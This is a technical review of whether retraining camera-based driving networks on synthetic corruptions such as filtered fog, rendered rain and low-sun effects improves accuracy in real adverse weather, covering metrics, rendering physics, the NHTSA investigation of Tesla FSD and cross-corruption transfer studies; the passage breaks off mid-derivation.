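# Does retraining on artificially corrupted images make driving models work better in real weather?

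## Driving models, image corruptions and the weather they are meant to stand for

Camera-based driving software uses neural networks to find other vehicles in an image, mark out the road or choose a steering angle. These networks learn from large collections of labelled photographs. Most of the photographs show clear conditions because recording and labelling bad weather is costly and can be unsafe, as Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick point out in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025). The networks usually become less accurate in fog, rain, snow or darkness. A cheap and common remedy is to distort the clear photographs with software, for instance by blurring them or adding artificial fog, and then train the network further on the distorted copies.

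There is little doubt that retraining on artificially corrupted images makes a network better at handling distorted photographs. It is less certain that it helps in real weather, and much of the published evidence comes from artificial images.

Poor visibility already causes trouble for driving systems on public roads. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, as of March 18, 2026, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD either gave no alert that the cameras' performance was deteriorating or gave one only immediately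 before impact. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA listed six more incidents to analyze.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, lists the conditions at issue as glare, fog and airborne dust, with a footnote that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness. The case was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect degraded visibility and to warn the driver. It does not concern how Tesla trained its networks, so the case is not evidence for or against retraining on distorted images.

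### Three kinds of model and how researchers score them

An object detector, such as the widely used Faster R-CNN, draws a box around each car or pedestrian and gives it a class and a confidence. Its usual score is average precision (AP). A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box closely enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision, so AP averages precision over the whole range of recall, and then over the classes. For street scenes, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of AP that also averages over overlap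 requirements from 50% to 95%. This version is strict, which is why a respectable detector can score only about 36 out of 100 on clear images.

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel, so IoU here compares sets of pixels. If a model marks 100 pixels as car, 100 pixels belong to a car, and 80 pixels are in both sets, the IoU for that class is 80/120, or about 0.67. The mIoU is the mean over all classes, so a rare class such as bicycle riders counts as much as a common one such as road. Some papers report mIoU on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

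The third kind of model produces driving commands. DAVE-2, a small network common in testing research, takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle and, in some versions, a throttle setting. It learns by imitating recorded driving. Researchers can test such a network on stored images by measuring how far its steering angle is from the recorded one, but a closed-loop test, in which each command moves the vehicle and so determines the next image, is more telling. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) ran closed-loop tests of DAVE-2 in two simulators. Their main score is the success rate, the share of test roads the car completes. A run fails if the car leaves its lane or takes more than 200 seconds. A second score, the completion rate, is how much of the road the car covered before the run ended.

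These scores cannot be converted into one another. When Lambertenghi and colleagues added artificial snow to the images, the segmentation model SegFormer's IoU, averaged over five strengths of snow, fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. With a snow filter from the same software, DAVE-2's success rate fell from 100% to 30% in one simulator but only to 96% in the other. The two networks have different designs and saw different scenes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task. It does show that a segmentation score can be a poor guide to whether a car stays on the road.

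### Training on one distribution, driving in another

Training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average error on the training data small:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is the correct answer (boxes, pixel classes or a steering angle), $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong that output is. $P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution from which the training images come, which in practice means an average over a finite set of mostly clear photographs. A car in a snowstorm draws its images from a different distribution, $P_{\text{weather}}$, and the quantity that matters to its passengers is

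$$R_{\text{weather}}(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{weather}}}\big[\ell(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\,y)\big].$$

The first formula does not constrain the second. The mismatch between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. A network can do very well on $P_{\text{train}}$ by relying on cues, such as fine texture or strong contrast, that snow or darkness removes.

Data augmentation is meant to narrow the gap by changing the training data. Software applies a distortion $T$ to an image and keeps the label, so the pair $(x, y)$ yields a new pair $(T(x), y)$. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data consists of such pairs, the network learns from the mixture $(1-\lambda)P_{\text{train}} + \lambda P_T$, where $P_T$ is the distribution of the distorted pairs. The method is appealing mainly because the distorted images don't need to be labeled again.

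A distorted image should keep its original label only if the distortion leaves the right answer unchanged. Lambertenghi and colleagues dropped rotation from their tests because a large rotation can turn the road upside down. They also left every shift and rescaling out of the segmentation tests because the pixel labels would have had to move with the picture. The problem is subtler with heavy artificial fog. If the fog completely hides a distant car, the label still marks a car where the image contains only grey.

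In fine-tuning, or retraining, engineers take the finished weights $\hat\theta$ and continue training on distorted images, usually briefly. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained SegFormer for ten epochs (passes through the training set) on clear simulated scenes, then for one epoch on distorted ones. Whether such fine-tuning lowers $R_{\text{weather}}$ depends on how closely $P_T$ resembles $P_{\text{weather}}$ in the features that the network uses.

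### The common corruptions

The standard collection of distortions comes from image classification. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced it in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the large photograph collection ImageNet. It contains 15 distortions, each at five severities, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which scatter random errors over the pixels
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
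- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression

Michaelis and colleagues adapted the software to images of any size and applied it to three object-detection datasets, one of them of street scenes. Eleven of the 15 distortions are not weather, and "brightness" counts as weather only under a loose definition. Of the three conditions in NHTSA's letter, the list includes fog but not glare or airborne dust.

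The severity levels are steps on an arbitrary scale. Level 3 fog does not correspond to any visibility in metres, and it need not be as hard for a network as level 3 noise. Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for detectors to perform better on distortions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but preserve local structure, whereas impulse noise severely harms detection even though it changes few pixels.

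Two summary scores go with the collection. Let $P_{c,s}$ be a model's score (its AP, for instance) on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ its score on the undistorted images. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages all 75 combinations, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the clean score:

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

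Michaelis and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on ordinary street photographs. It scored 36.4 AP on clean images and an average of 12.2 over the corruptions, so it kept about a third of its performance (an rPC of 12.2/36.4). They trained a second copy on the same photographs plus versions repainted in the textures of randomly chosen paintings. That copy scored 36.3 on clean images and an average of 17.2 over the corruptions, for an rPC of 17.2/36.3 = 47.4%.

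A third copy, trained only on the repainted versions, had the highest rPC, at about 52%, but it scored only 14.7 on corrupted images and 28.5 on clean ones. The ratio rose largely because the clean score, its denominator, fell, so rPC needs to be read beside the other two numbers. An average over 15 distortions can also mislead, because a model may raise its mPC by doing better on noise and JPEG compression without improving in fog.

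Michaelis and colleagues also specify that the 15 corruptions are only for testing, as a sample of conditions the network has not seen, and that developers who want to tune a model should use four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). If an engineer retrains on the 15 and then reports mPC, the score measures how well the network learned those particular corruptions, which is legitimate but no longer a test of unfamiliar conditions.

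### Four kinds of test that papers call "weather"

A paper that reports better results "in fog" may mean any of the following.

- A pixel filter changes a photograph by formula, with no information about how far away anything is. The common corruptions are of this kind. Driving studies often apply them to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from clear conditions with a class label for every pixel.
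- Rendered weather also starts from a real photograph, but adds fog, rain or snow with a physical model of light, usually using the distance to each pixel. Foggy Cityscapes does this to the Cityscapes images at three densities, which it states as an attenuation coefficient $\beta$, the rate at which fog weakens light per metre.
- Simulated weather belongs to a wholly artificial scene from a driving simulator or game engine. Virtual KITTI, for example, recreates five real drives in 21,260 computer-generated frames, each available in sun, fog, rain, overcast, morning and sunset versions. Simulators also host most closed-loop tests.
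- Real weather means recordings from actual fog, rain, snow, darkness or low sun. BDD100K holds 100,000 driving videos with notes on weather and time of day. nuScenes holds 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore with cameras, radar and laser scanners, some of them in rain or at night. ACDC consists of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and night, each with a clear-weather image of the same place.

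Trained neural networks can paint weather onto images as well, though researchers use such generated weather mainly as training material.

How much the choice of test matters is visible in the results that Michaelis and colleagues report for Faster R-CNN with ordinary training, before any remedy:

| Test images | Kind of test | AP in clear conditions | AP in the test | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
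| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | pixel filter | 36.4 | 12.2 | about 33% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thinnest fog | rendered | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thickest fog | rendered | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |
| BDD100K, rain | real | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |
| BDD100K, snow | real | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
| BDD100K, night | real | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |

The table does not prove that real weather is mild. The BDD100K rows come from detectors trained on that dataset's own clear or daytime images, and Michaelis and colleagues acknowledge that many of its "rainy" pictures merely show wet roads. Even so, a loss of two thirds and a loss of one per cent can both appear in the literature as the effect of bad conditions on a detector.

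Some papers make this worse by calling simulated conditions "real-world". Michaelis and colleagues count Foggy Cityscapes among their tests of "real-world distortions", although its fog is simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues write of "real-world weather conditions in the Udacity simulator", where a game engine generates both the weather and the road.

In the notation above, each kind of test has its own distribution and so its own average loss, and lowering one loss puts no limit on the others. Retraining on a fog filter should lower the loss on filtered images almost by construction. Rendered fog thickens properly with distance, but the photograph underneath still shows the dry road and light traffic of a clear day. A simulator can wet the road and dim the sky, but a network trained and tested entirely inside one simulator is never exposed to real photographs. Each step towards real weather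 adds something the previous test lacked, so any gain has to be measured again.

In real recordings, the streets and the traffic change along with the weather. Shapiro and colleagues tested a segmentation model on ACDC after fine-tuning it on clear ACDC images only. It reached an mIoU of 78.6 in clear weather and 57.8 at night, but 83.5 in fog. Fog presumably does not help a camera, so the foggy images may contain easier scenes. A difference in a model's scores between two weather conditions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the weather itself. It is safer to test a retrained and an unretrained model on the same real images and compare their scores.

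## How synthetic fog, rain and low sun are made, and what they leave out

Software can add weather to a photograph in ways that range from a single line of arithmetic to a simulation of individual raindrops. The simplest methods need only the photograph. Methods that model the physics more closely also need the distance to everything in the scene, which engineers have to estimate because an ordinary camera does not record it.

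Below, $x$ is the position of a single pixel, not a whole image as in the previous section. $J(x)$ is the pixel's value in the clear photograph, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $I(x)$ is its value after the effect is added. A colour image has three such values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The software sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

### Filters that use only pixel values

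Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, link most of their 15 common corruptions to something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, for example, and zoom blur when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The exact rules are in the program code, and the software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy. For all but very small images, four of the rules are:

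- Gaussian noise: $I(x) = J(x) + n(x)$, where $n(x)$ is a random number from a bell curve centred on 0. Its standard deviation rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5.
- Shot noise: $I(x) = \text{Poisson}(c\,J(x))/c$. This imitates a sensor that counts particles of light, with $c$ as the average count for a white pixel. It falls from 60 to 3.
- Brightness: $V'(x) = V(x) + b$, where $V$ is the largest of the pixel's three colour values and $b$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5.
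- Contrast: $I(x) = m + c\,(J(x) - m)$, where $m$ is the average over the image and $c$ falls from 0.4 to 0.05.

The brightness filter only adds light, so it can't simulate dusk or night. Shot noise adds the grain of a low-light photograph but leaves the average brightness almost unchanged. Researchers who want darkness have to add their own filter. *RESBev* (2026), a study of driving networks that build an overhead view from camera images, multiplies pixel values by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3 for darkness, so its second and third levels are almost the same. For brightness, it multiplies them by 1.3, 1.8 or 2.2. Multiplying by 2.2 turns every value above 0.45 pure white, which erases any detail there.

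The snow corruption consists of random white specks, which the software enlarges, smears in one direction and lays over a whitened copy of the image. For frost, it blends in a stored picture of frost. Neither uses distance, and nor does the fog corruption, whose formula is

$$I(x) = \frac{M}{M+c}\,\big(J(x) + c\,p(x)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the brightest value in the photograph, $p(x)$ is a cloudy random pattern with values from 0 to 1, and $c$ sets its strength. The pattern comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which starts with a coarse grid of points, gives each midpoint the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on successively finer grids with smaller offsets. Every image gets a new pattern. The strength $c$ is 1.5 at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 have the same strength, 2.5, and differ only in how grainy the pattern is.

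The factor $M/(M+c)$ reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels by the same proportion everywhere, so a truck five metres ahead fades as much as one 200 metres ahead. In a photograph that contains some pure white ($M = 1$), 40% of the contrast remains at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Real fog hides distant objects first. Its droplets scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight. The standard optical model has one term for each effect. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to make Foggy Cityscapes:

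$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

- $I(x)$ is the foggy image and $J(x)$ the clear one.
- $d(x)$ is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
- $\beta$ is the fog's attenuation coefficient, per metre.
- $t(x)$ is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.
- $A$ is the atmospheric light, the colour of the fog itself.

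Two points at the same distance, with clear values $J_1$ and $J_2$, differ in the foggy image by $(J_1 - J_2)\,t$, because $A$ cancels out. The transmission $t$ is therefore also the fraction of contrast that remains. For $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, it is $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$ at 10 m, $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ at 50 m and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ at 100 m. Meteorologists define the limit of visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is $2.996/\beta$, or about 150 m here.

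| Distance | Contrast left in fog with β = 0.02 | Contrast left by the fog filter, severity 1 | Contrast left by the fog filter, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 40% | 25% |
| 50 m | 37% | 40% | 25% |
| 100 m | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 150 m | 5% | 40% | 25% |

The filter matches this fog at only one distance, about 46 m at severity 1 and 69 m at severity 5. It removes too much contrast from anything nearer and too little from anything farther away. A network trained on the filtered images can learn to cope with a general loss of contrast, but those images never show a queue of traffic in which the nearest car is sharp and the third has almost disappeared.

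Rendered fog also brings an object's brightness closer to the fog's as distance increases. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8, a dark car with a brightness of 0.2 in clear air appears as 0.31 at 10 m, 0.58 at 50 m and 0.72 at 100 m.

The hard part is finding $d(x)$. Sakaridis and colleagues used pairs of Cityscapes photographs taken by two cameras side by side. A matching program estimates depth from how far each point shifts between the two images, but it leaves holes and large errors. The researchers threw out depths where the matched pixels clearly differed in colour. They then divided the image into roughly 2,000 small patches and fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable depths. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. After converting depth to distance and computing $t(x)$, they smoothed the result so that changes in the fog followed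 the outlines of objects.

The conversion from depth to distance is easy to overlook. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* that driving datasets usually store depth measured from the image plane, but light travels to the camera along a slanted line. For a point 30 degrees to one side, that line is about 15% longer than the stored depth.

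The quality of the depth map has a small effect on the results. A segmentation model that Sakaridis and colleagues retrained on their fog scored an mIoU of 37.8 on real foggy photographs, compared with 36.2 when they filled the holes in the depth map with the nearest available depth and skipped the smoothing. Hahner and colleagues avoided the problem by adding fog to 25,000 computer-generated street scenes, where the exact depth is known. They acknowledge that such scenes may lack the richness of real ones.

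Even with perfect depth, the original photograph can make the fog look unrealistic. Most Cityscapes scenes have a clear sky, and their strong contrast and sharp shadows remain visible under the artificial fog. The software also takes $A$ from a pixel in the image, and sometimes that pixel is not sky. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only scenes with an overcast sky and a correct sky pixel, which left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images. Hahner and colleagues found a related problem under cloudless skies, where the software took $A$ from a blue pixel and produced blue fog.

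Later methods fix some of these problems. Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024), in *A-BDD*, made 35 altered versions of each of 1,820 fair-weather photographs from BDD100K. They used a neural network to estimate depth from each photograph alone. For dense fog, they first turned the sky grey and weakened the colours, then made the fog's opacity and blur depend on distance.

### Rain, drop by drop

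Rain is harder to render than fog. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) explain in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* that fog is steady and only reduces contrast with distance, while raindrops are up to 10 mm across, fall at up to 10 metres per second and need separate treatment. They class about 10 mm of rain per hour as moderate and more than 50 mm per hour as heavy. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) extended their rendering method in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*. The extended method takes a clear photograph, a depth map and a chosen rainfall rate, and renders the rain in five steps.

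**Attenuation.** Most drops are too small or too far away to see individually, but together they form a thin veil. The method treats this veil much like fog, with a transmission of

$$t(x) = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d(x)},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. The paper's formula gives no unit for the depth $d$, and Tremblay and colleagues store it in metres in their software's input files. In the formula, however, it has to be in kilometres. Montero-Martínez and García-García (2025), in *The influence of rainfall on the extinction coefficient*, cite earlier measurements of the same kind of power law, expressed per kilometre, with coefficients of 0.25 to 0.32 for widespread rain. In kilometres, the formula gives a visibility of about 700 m in rain of 50 mm per hour. In metres, it would give 70 centimetres.

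Rain reduces contrast less than fog does. At 100 m, 65% of the contrast remains in rain of 50 mm per hour and 34% at 200 mm per hour, an extreme rate that usually lasts only minutes, compared with 14% in the fog of the worked example. The formula may overstate the effect of rain in some storms. At two sites in Mexico, Montero-Martínez and García-García saw visibility drop below 1 km only in the most intense periods, above about 60 mm per hour. By the formula, visibility would fall to 1 km at about 29 mm per hour. Drop sizes vary between types of rain, so no single formula fits them all.

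To make synthetic rain, a particle simulator computes the position and movement of every drop larger than 1 mm. It uses the camera's calibration, the vehicle's speed and drop sizes recorded in Ottawa. Each drop leaves a streak because it moves while the shutter is open. A drop falling at 10 metres per second moves 5 cm during a 5-millisecond exposure.

Few drops appear large enough in the image to need this treatment. For a stationary camera like the one used in KITTI, an older driving dataset, Tremblay and colleagues calculated that 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more in rain of 50 mm per hour, and 0.7% do at 5 mm per hour. The remaining drops, about 99%, make up the veil.

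A falling raindrop wobbles and gathers light from a 165-degree field, far wider than the camera's view. Tracing that light exactly would take too long, so the software picks the best match from a library of 20 rain streaks, each with 10 variations in wobble, and stretches it to fit the drop's simulated path. It then estimates the light around the drop by extending the photograph beyond its edges. The streak's colour is 94% the average light within the drop's field of view and 6% the average of all the surroundings.

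**Blending.** The software blurs streaks that lie outside the camera's focus and combines them with the veiled image $I_{\text{att}}$:

$$I_{\text{rain}}(x) = \Big(1 - \frac{\alpha\,\tau_1}{T}\Big)\,I_{\text{att}}(x) + S\,\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_0}$$

$S$ is the brightness of the streak at that pixel and $\alpha$ its opacity. $T$ is the exposure time, $\tau_1$ is the time the drop spends over the pixel, and $\tau_0$ is the corresponding time for the streak in the library. Because $\tau_1$ is usually a small part of $T$, the background shows through, so the streaks are faint and visible mainly against dark surfaces, as in real photographs of heavy rain.

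**Exposure correction.** Rain clouds darken a scene, and a camera normally compensates, so the last step rescales the image to the average brightness of the clear original. This assumes that the camera compensates completely, but real recordings don't support that assumption. Tremblay and colleagues themselves describe the rainy images in nuScenes as dark and gloomy.

The finished pictures contain physically reasonable drops over a dry street. Tremblay and colleagues report how realistic the rain looked to 67 people, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Real photographs averaged 0.77 and these images 0.44. Images in which a neural network had painted a wet look, without any controllable rainfall, scored 0.68. The ratings suggest that people judge rain more by the road surface than by the streaks, but they do not show what a driving model would learn from the images.

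Some newer methods also simulate water on the ground. *RainyGS* (2025) reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs taken from several angles, then simulates drops, splashes and shallow water with reflections at more than 30 frames per second. *The design and validation of a rain model*, by Brophy, Deegan and colleagues, uses a commercial driving simulator to trace light through individual drops in a fully artificial scene. This requires so much computation that the paper also offers a less demanding version, in which an attenuation field tuned against the full simulation replaces part of the rain.

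### The parts of a sunset

Low sun changes an image in at least four ways, and a brightness or colour filter can imitate only some of them.

Colour is the easiest part of low sun to imitate. Multiplying the red values by a little more than 1 and the blue values by a little less gives the whole picture a warm tint. In a real sunset the tint is uneven, because surfaces facing the sun turn orange while those in shadow receive mostly bluish light from the sky. A camera's automatic white balance may also remove some of the colour before the image reaches the network.

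A filter can also approximate camera exposure. A camera facing the sun usually shortens its exposure, which darkens cars and the road surface, and multiplying pixel values by a number below 1 has a similar effect. The match is rough because stored pixel values are not proportional to light. With the common conversion curve (a power of 1/2.2), multiplying stored values by 0.3 corresponds to cutting the light to about 7%. The filter also darkens the sky, whereas in a real photograph the sun and the sky around it can stay white above a nearly black road.

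Glare is a bright veil that sunlight adds to the image when it scatters inside the lens and on the windscreen. The camera records $I(x) = J(x) + G(x)$, where $J$ is the image without glare and $G$ is the veil, which is brightest around the sun. A brightness filter adds the same amount everywhere, so it misses the main danger of low sun on a straight road, which is that the veil can cover distant vehicles and traffic lights.

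A filter that only recolours pixels cannot add the long shadows of a low sun. An object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $h/\tan(e)$ on flat ground when the sun is at an angle $e$ above the horizon. For a car 1.5 m high, that is 1.5 m at 45 degrees, 8.5 m at 10 degrees and 17 m at 5 degrees. Drawing such a shadow requires the shape and position of the car as well as the direction of the sun. The filter gives a midday picture evening colours but leaves its midday shadows in place.

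To simulate low sun, Assion and colleagues' software uses a map of the pixel classes to find the sky, adds a sun there, and then strengthens the colours. It uses the sun's position and the depth map to project each object's outline onto the road as a shadow, and it also shades the objects themselves. In a driving simulator, the shadows follow automatically from the sun's position, but realistic glare still requires a model of the lens and the exposure.

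### What most methods leave out

Computer-graphics specialists have long recognized more of rain's visual effects. *Artist Directable Real Time Rain Rendering in City Environments*, a chapter from a graphics course, includes puddles and ripples, splashes, water running off objects, and misty halos around bright lights, all rendered for an artificial city. Adding these effects to an existing photograph is harder because the software has to work out the shape of the street and the light sources from a flat image.

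The streak-and-veil method leaves roads dry, whereas a real wet street mirrors lights and vehicles and hides lane markings. Of the method's omissions, this one has the most direct evidence. Tremblay and colleagues used a neural network to make nuScenes photographs look wet, then rendered the same amount of rain on top. A depth-estimation model's error was 80% to 100% higher than with the rendered rain alone, and object detection also deteriorated more. But the network also blurred the whole image, because the real rainy photographs it learned from contained out-of-focus drops on the lens, so the extra error cannot all be attributed to wetness.

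Assion and colleagues measured how closely sets of images resemble each other using Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares how two sets activate a standard image-recognition network. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. In BDD100K, the FID between real clear-weather photographs and real rainy ones was 73.6. It was 62.0 between real rainy photographs and fair-weather ones given an artificial grey sky and street reflections. Much of that improvement may come from the sky, since real overcast photographs without rain had an FID of 64.9 from the rainy ones.

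Drops on the lens or windscreen also matter, although none of these studies isolated their effect. In the nuScenes recordings, Tremblay and colleagues found no visible falling rain, only a dark sky and blurred drops on the lens. The object detector YOLOv2 still lost about half its score there compared with clear weather. (The paper's text and table give different scores, but the loss is similar in both.) Artificial rain of 200 mm per hour on KITTI images lowered six detectors' scores by between 12% and about 30%. The two results come from different streets and different training, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the lens drops. The nuScenes result does show that a detector can do badly in rain even when no streaks are visible, and streaks are the part of rain that the renderer models in most detail.

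For the other omissions, the case rests on physics and common sense:

- **Spray.** Tyres throw up a moving white cloud that can hide the vehicle ahead. It depends on speed and standing water as much as on rainfall, and neither Tremblay and colleagues nor Assion and colleagues render it.
- **Headlight glow.** The fog model uses a single value of $A$ for the whole image, which Sakaridis and colleagues say is generally valid only by day. At night every lamp lights the fog around it. Assion and colleagues name the missing halos as a gap in earlier fog rendering, but their own images are also limited to daytime.
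- **Uneven fog.** Real fog drifts in banks and can be thinner near the ground than higher up. Sakaridis and colleagues expect uniform fog to be a good enough substitute if the transmission map is accurate. That is reasonable, but it is an expectation.
- **The camera's own processing.** A real camera reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts colour after the light has reached the sensor. Filters and renderers usually start from the finished photograph, so noise that a camera would have partly smoothed away appears at full strength. The fog model has a similar problem, because it describes amounts of light and the software applies it to stored pixel values.
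- **Road users.** People slow down, switch on headlights and carry umbrellas in the rain, and none of this appears when software adds rain to a clear photograph. Montero-Martínez and García-García cite records in which crash rates rise by 10% and injury rates by 8% during rainfall, partly because of slippery roads. Those figures describe human drivers and say nothing about how a network reacts to the changed scene. In a closed-loop test, a slippery road would also lengthen the car's braking distance, and changing the image cannot reproduce that.

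## Why training on one distortion can help or harm on another

Synthetic weather leaves out much of what real weather does to a street, so retraining on it helps in practice only if the network also improves in conditions missing from the training images. Researchers have several explanations of when that happens, and they have tested them mostly on image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide. These experiments take little enough computation to repeat in hundreds of variations, but a classifier doesn't have to find a distant pedestrian or steer a car, so the results are only a rough guide to driving models.

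### One network for each distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday classes such as car, dog and chair. They trained each copy from random weights on one kind of distortion at varying strengths. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

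The networks consistently beat human volunteers on the distortion they had trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others. The clearest failure was between uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

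Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on all eight but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the noise they had not seen. A network trained directly on that noise scored above 70%.

### Coarse and fine detail

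Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each made of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry coarse structure, such as a bright sky above a dark road. Narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry fine detail, such as the letters on a number plate. Photographs consist mostly of coarse structure, but networks can use both. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was above 30% on pictures reduced to blobs of colour, and about 50% on pictures that kept only fine detail that people can barely see.

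Distortions also differ in whether they mainly affect fine detail (high frequencies) or coarse structure (low frequencies). Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, but it obscures fine detail most because that detail is weak in photographs. Blur removes fine detail, while fog filters and contrast changes act mainly on coarse structure. Yin and colleagues proposed that training on noise makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on coarse structure. That should help against noise and blur but hurt in fog.

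Their results on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 mostly fit this prediction. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severities. The "coarse detail only" network received images with the fine detail filtered out. AutoAugment is a varied set of image operations chosen by an automatic search. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them.

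| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Coarse detail only | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 60.0 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |

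Training on noise lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on fog and 25 on contrast, but raised average accuracy over all the corruptions from 77.3% to 82.9%. Accuracy improved greatly on glass blur and fell slightly on motion blur.

The filtered network is the best evidence for the frequency explanation. It never trained on noise, but like the noise-trained network, it became more accurate on images with noise or blur and less accurate on images with fog or contrast changes. The pattern also held on full-size ImageNet images, where noise training lowered accuracy in fog from 57% to 47%.

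Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on impulse noise, a coloured form of salt-and-pepper noise, by 29 points (see the impulse-noise row), so the effect of training is not always as specific as Geirhos and colleagues found. One possible reason for the difference is that they added their uniform noise to grey pictures with contrast cut to 30%, so their two test conditions differed in more than the noise.

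### Noise with the same frequencies as fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on coarse noise should protect a network against fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the fog filter typically changes each wave pattern. They then created "fog noise" with the same typical strength in every pattern:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,U_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{ij}^2)$$

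Here $U_{ij}$ is one wave pattern, $\sigma_{ij}$ is the typical size of the change that fog makes to it, and $z_{ij}$ is a random number drawn separately for each pattern. A network was trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with this noise added, then tested on pictures with the ordinary fog filter.

| Fog severity | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
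| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The training made the network less sensitive to coarse wave patterns, but the network performed worse at every level of fog, by 28 points at the highest severity.

The formula for the fog filter in the previous section suggests why. Subtracting the clear picture $J$ from the foggy one $I$ leaves the change that fog makes:

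$$I(x) - J(x) = -\frac{c}{M+c}\,J(x) + \frac{Mc}{M+c}\,p(x)$$

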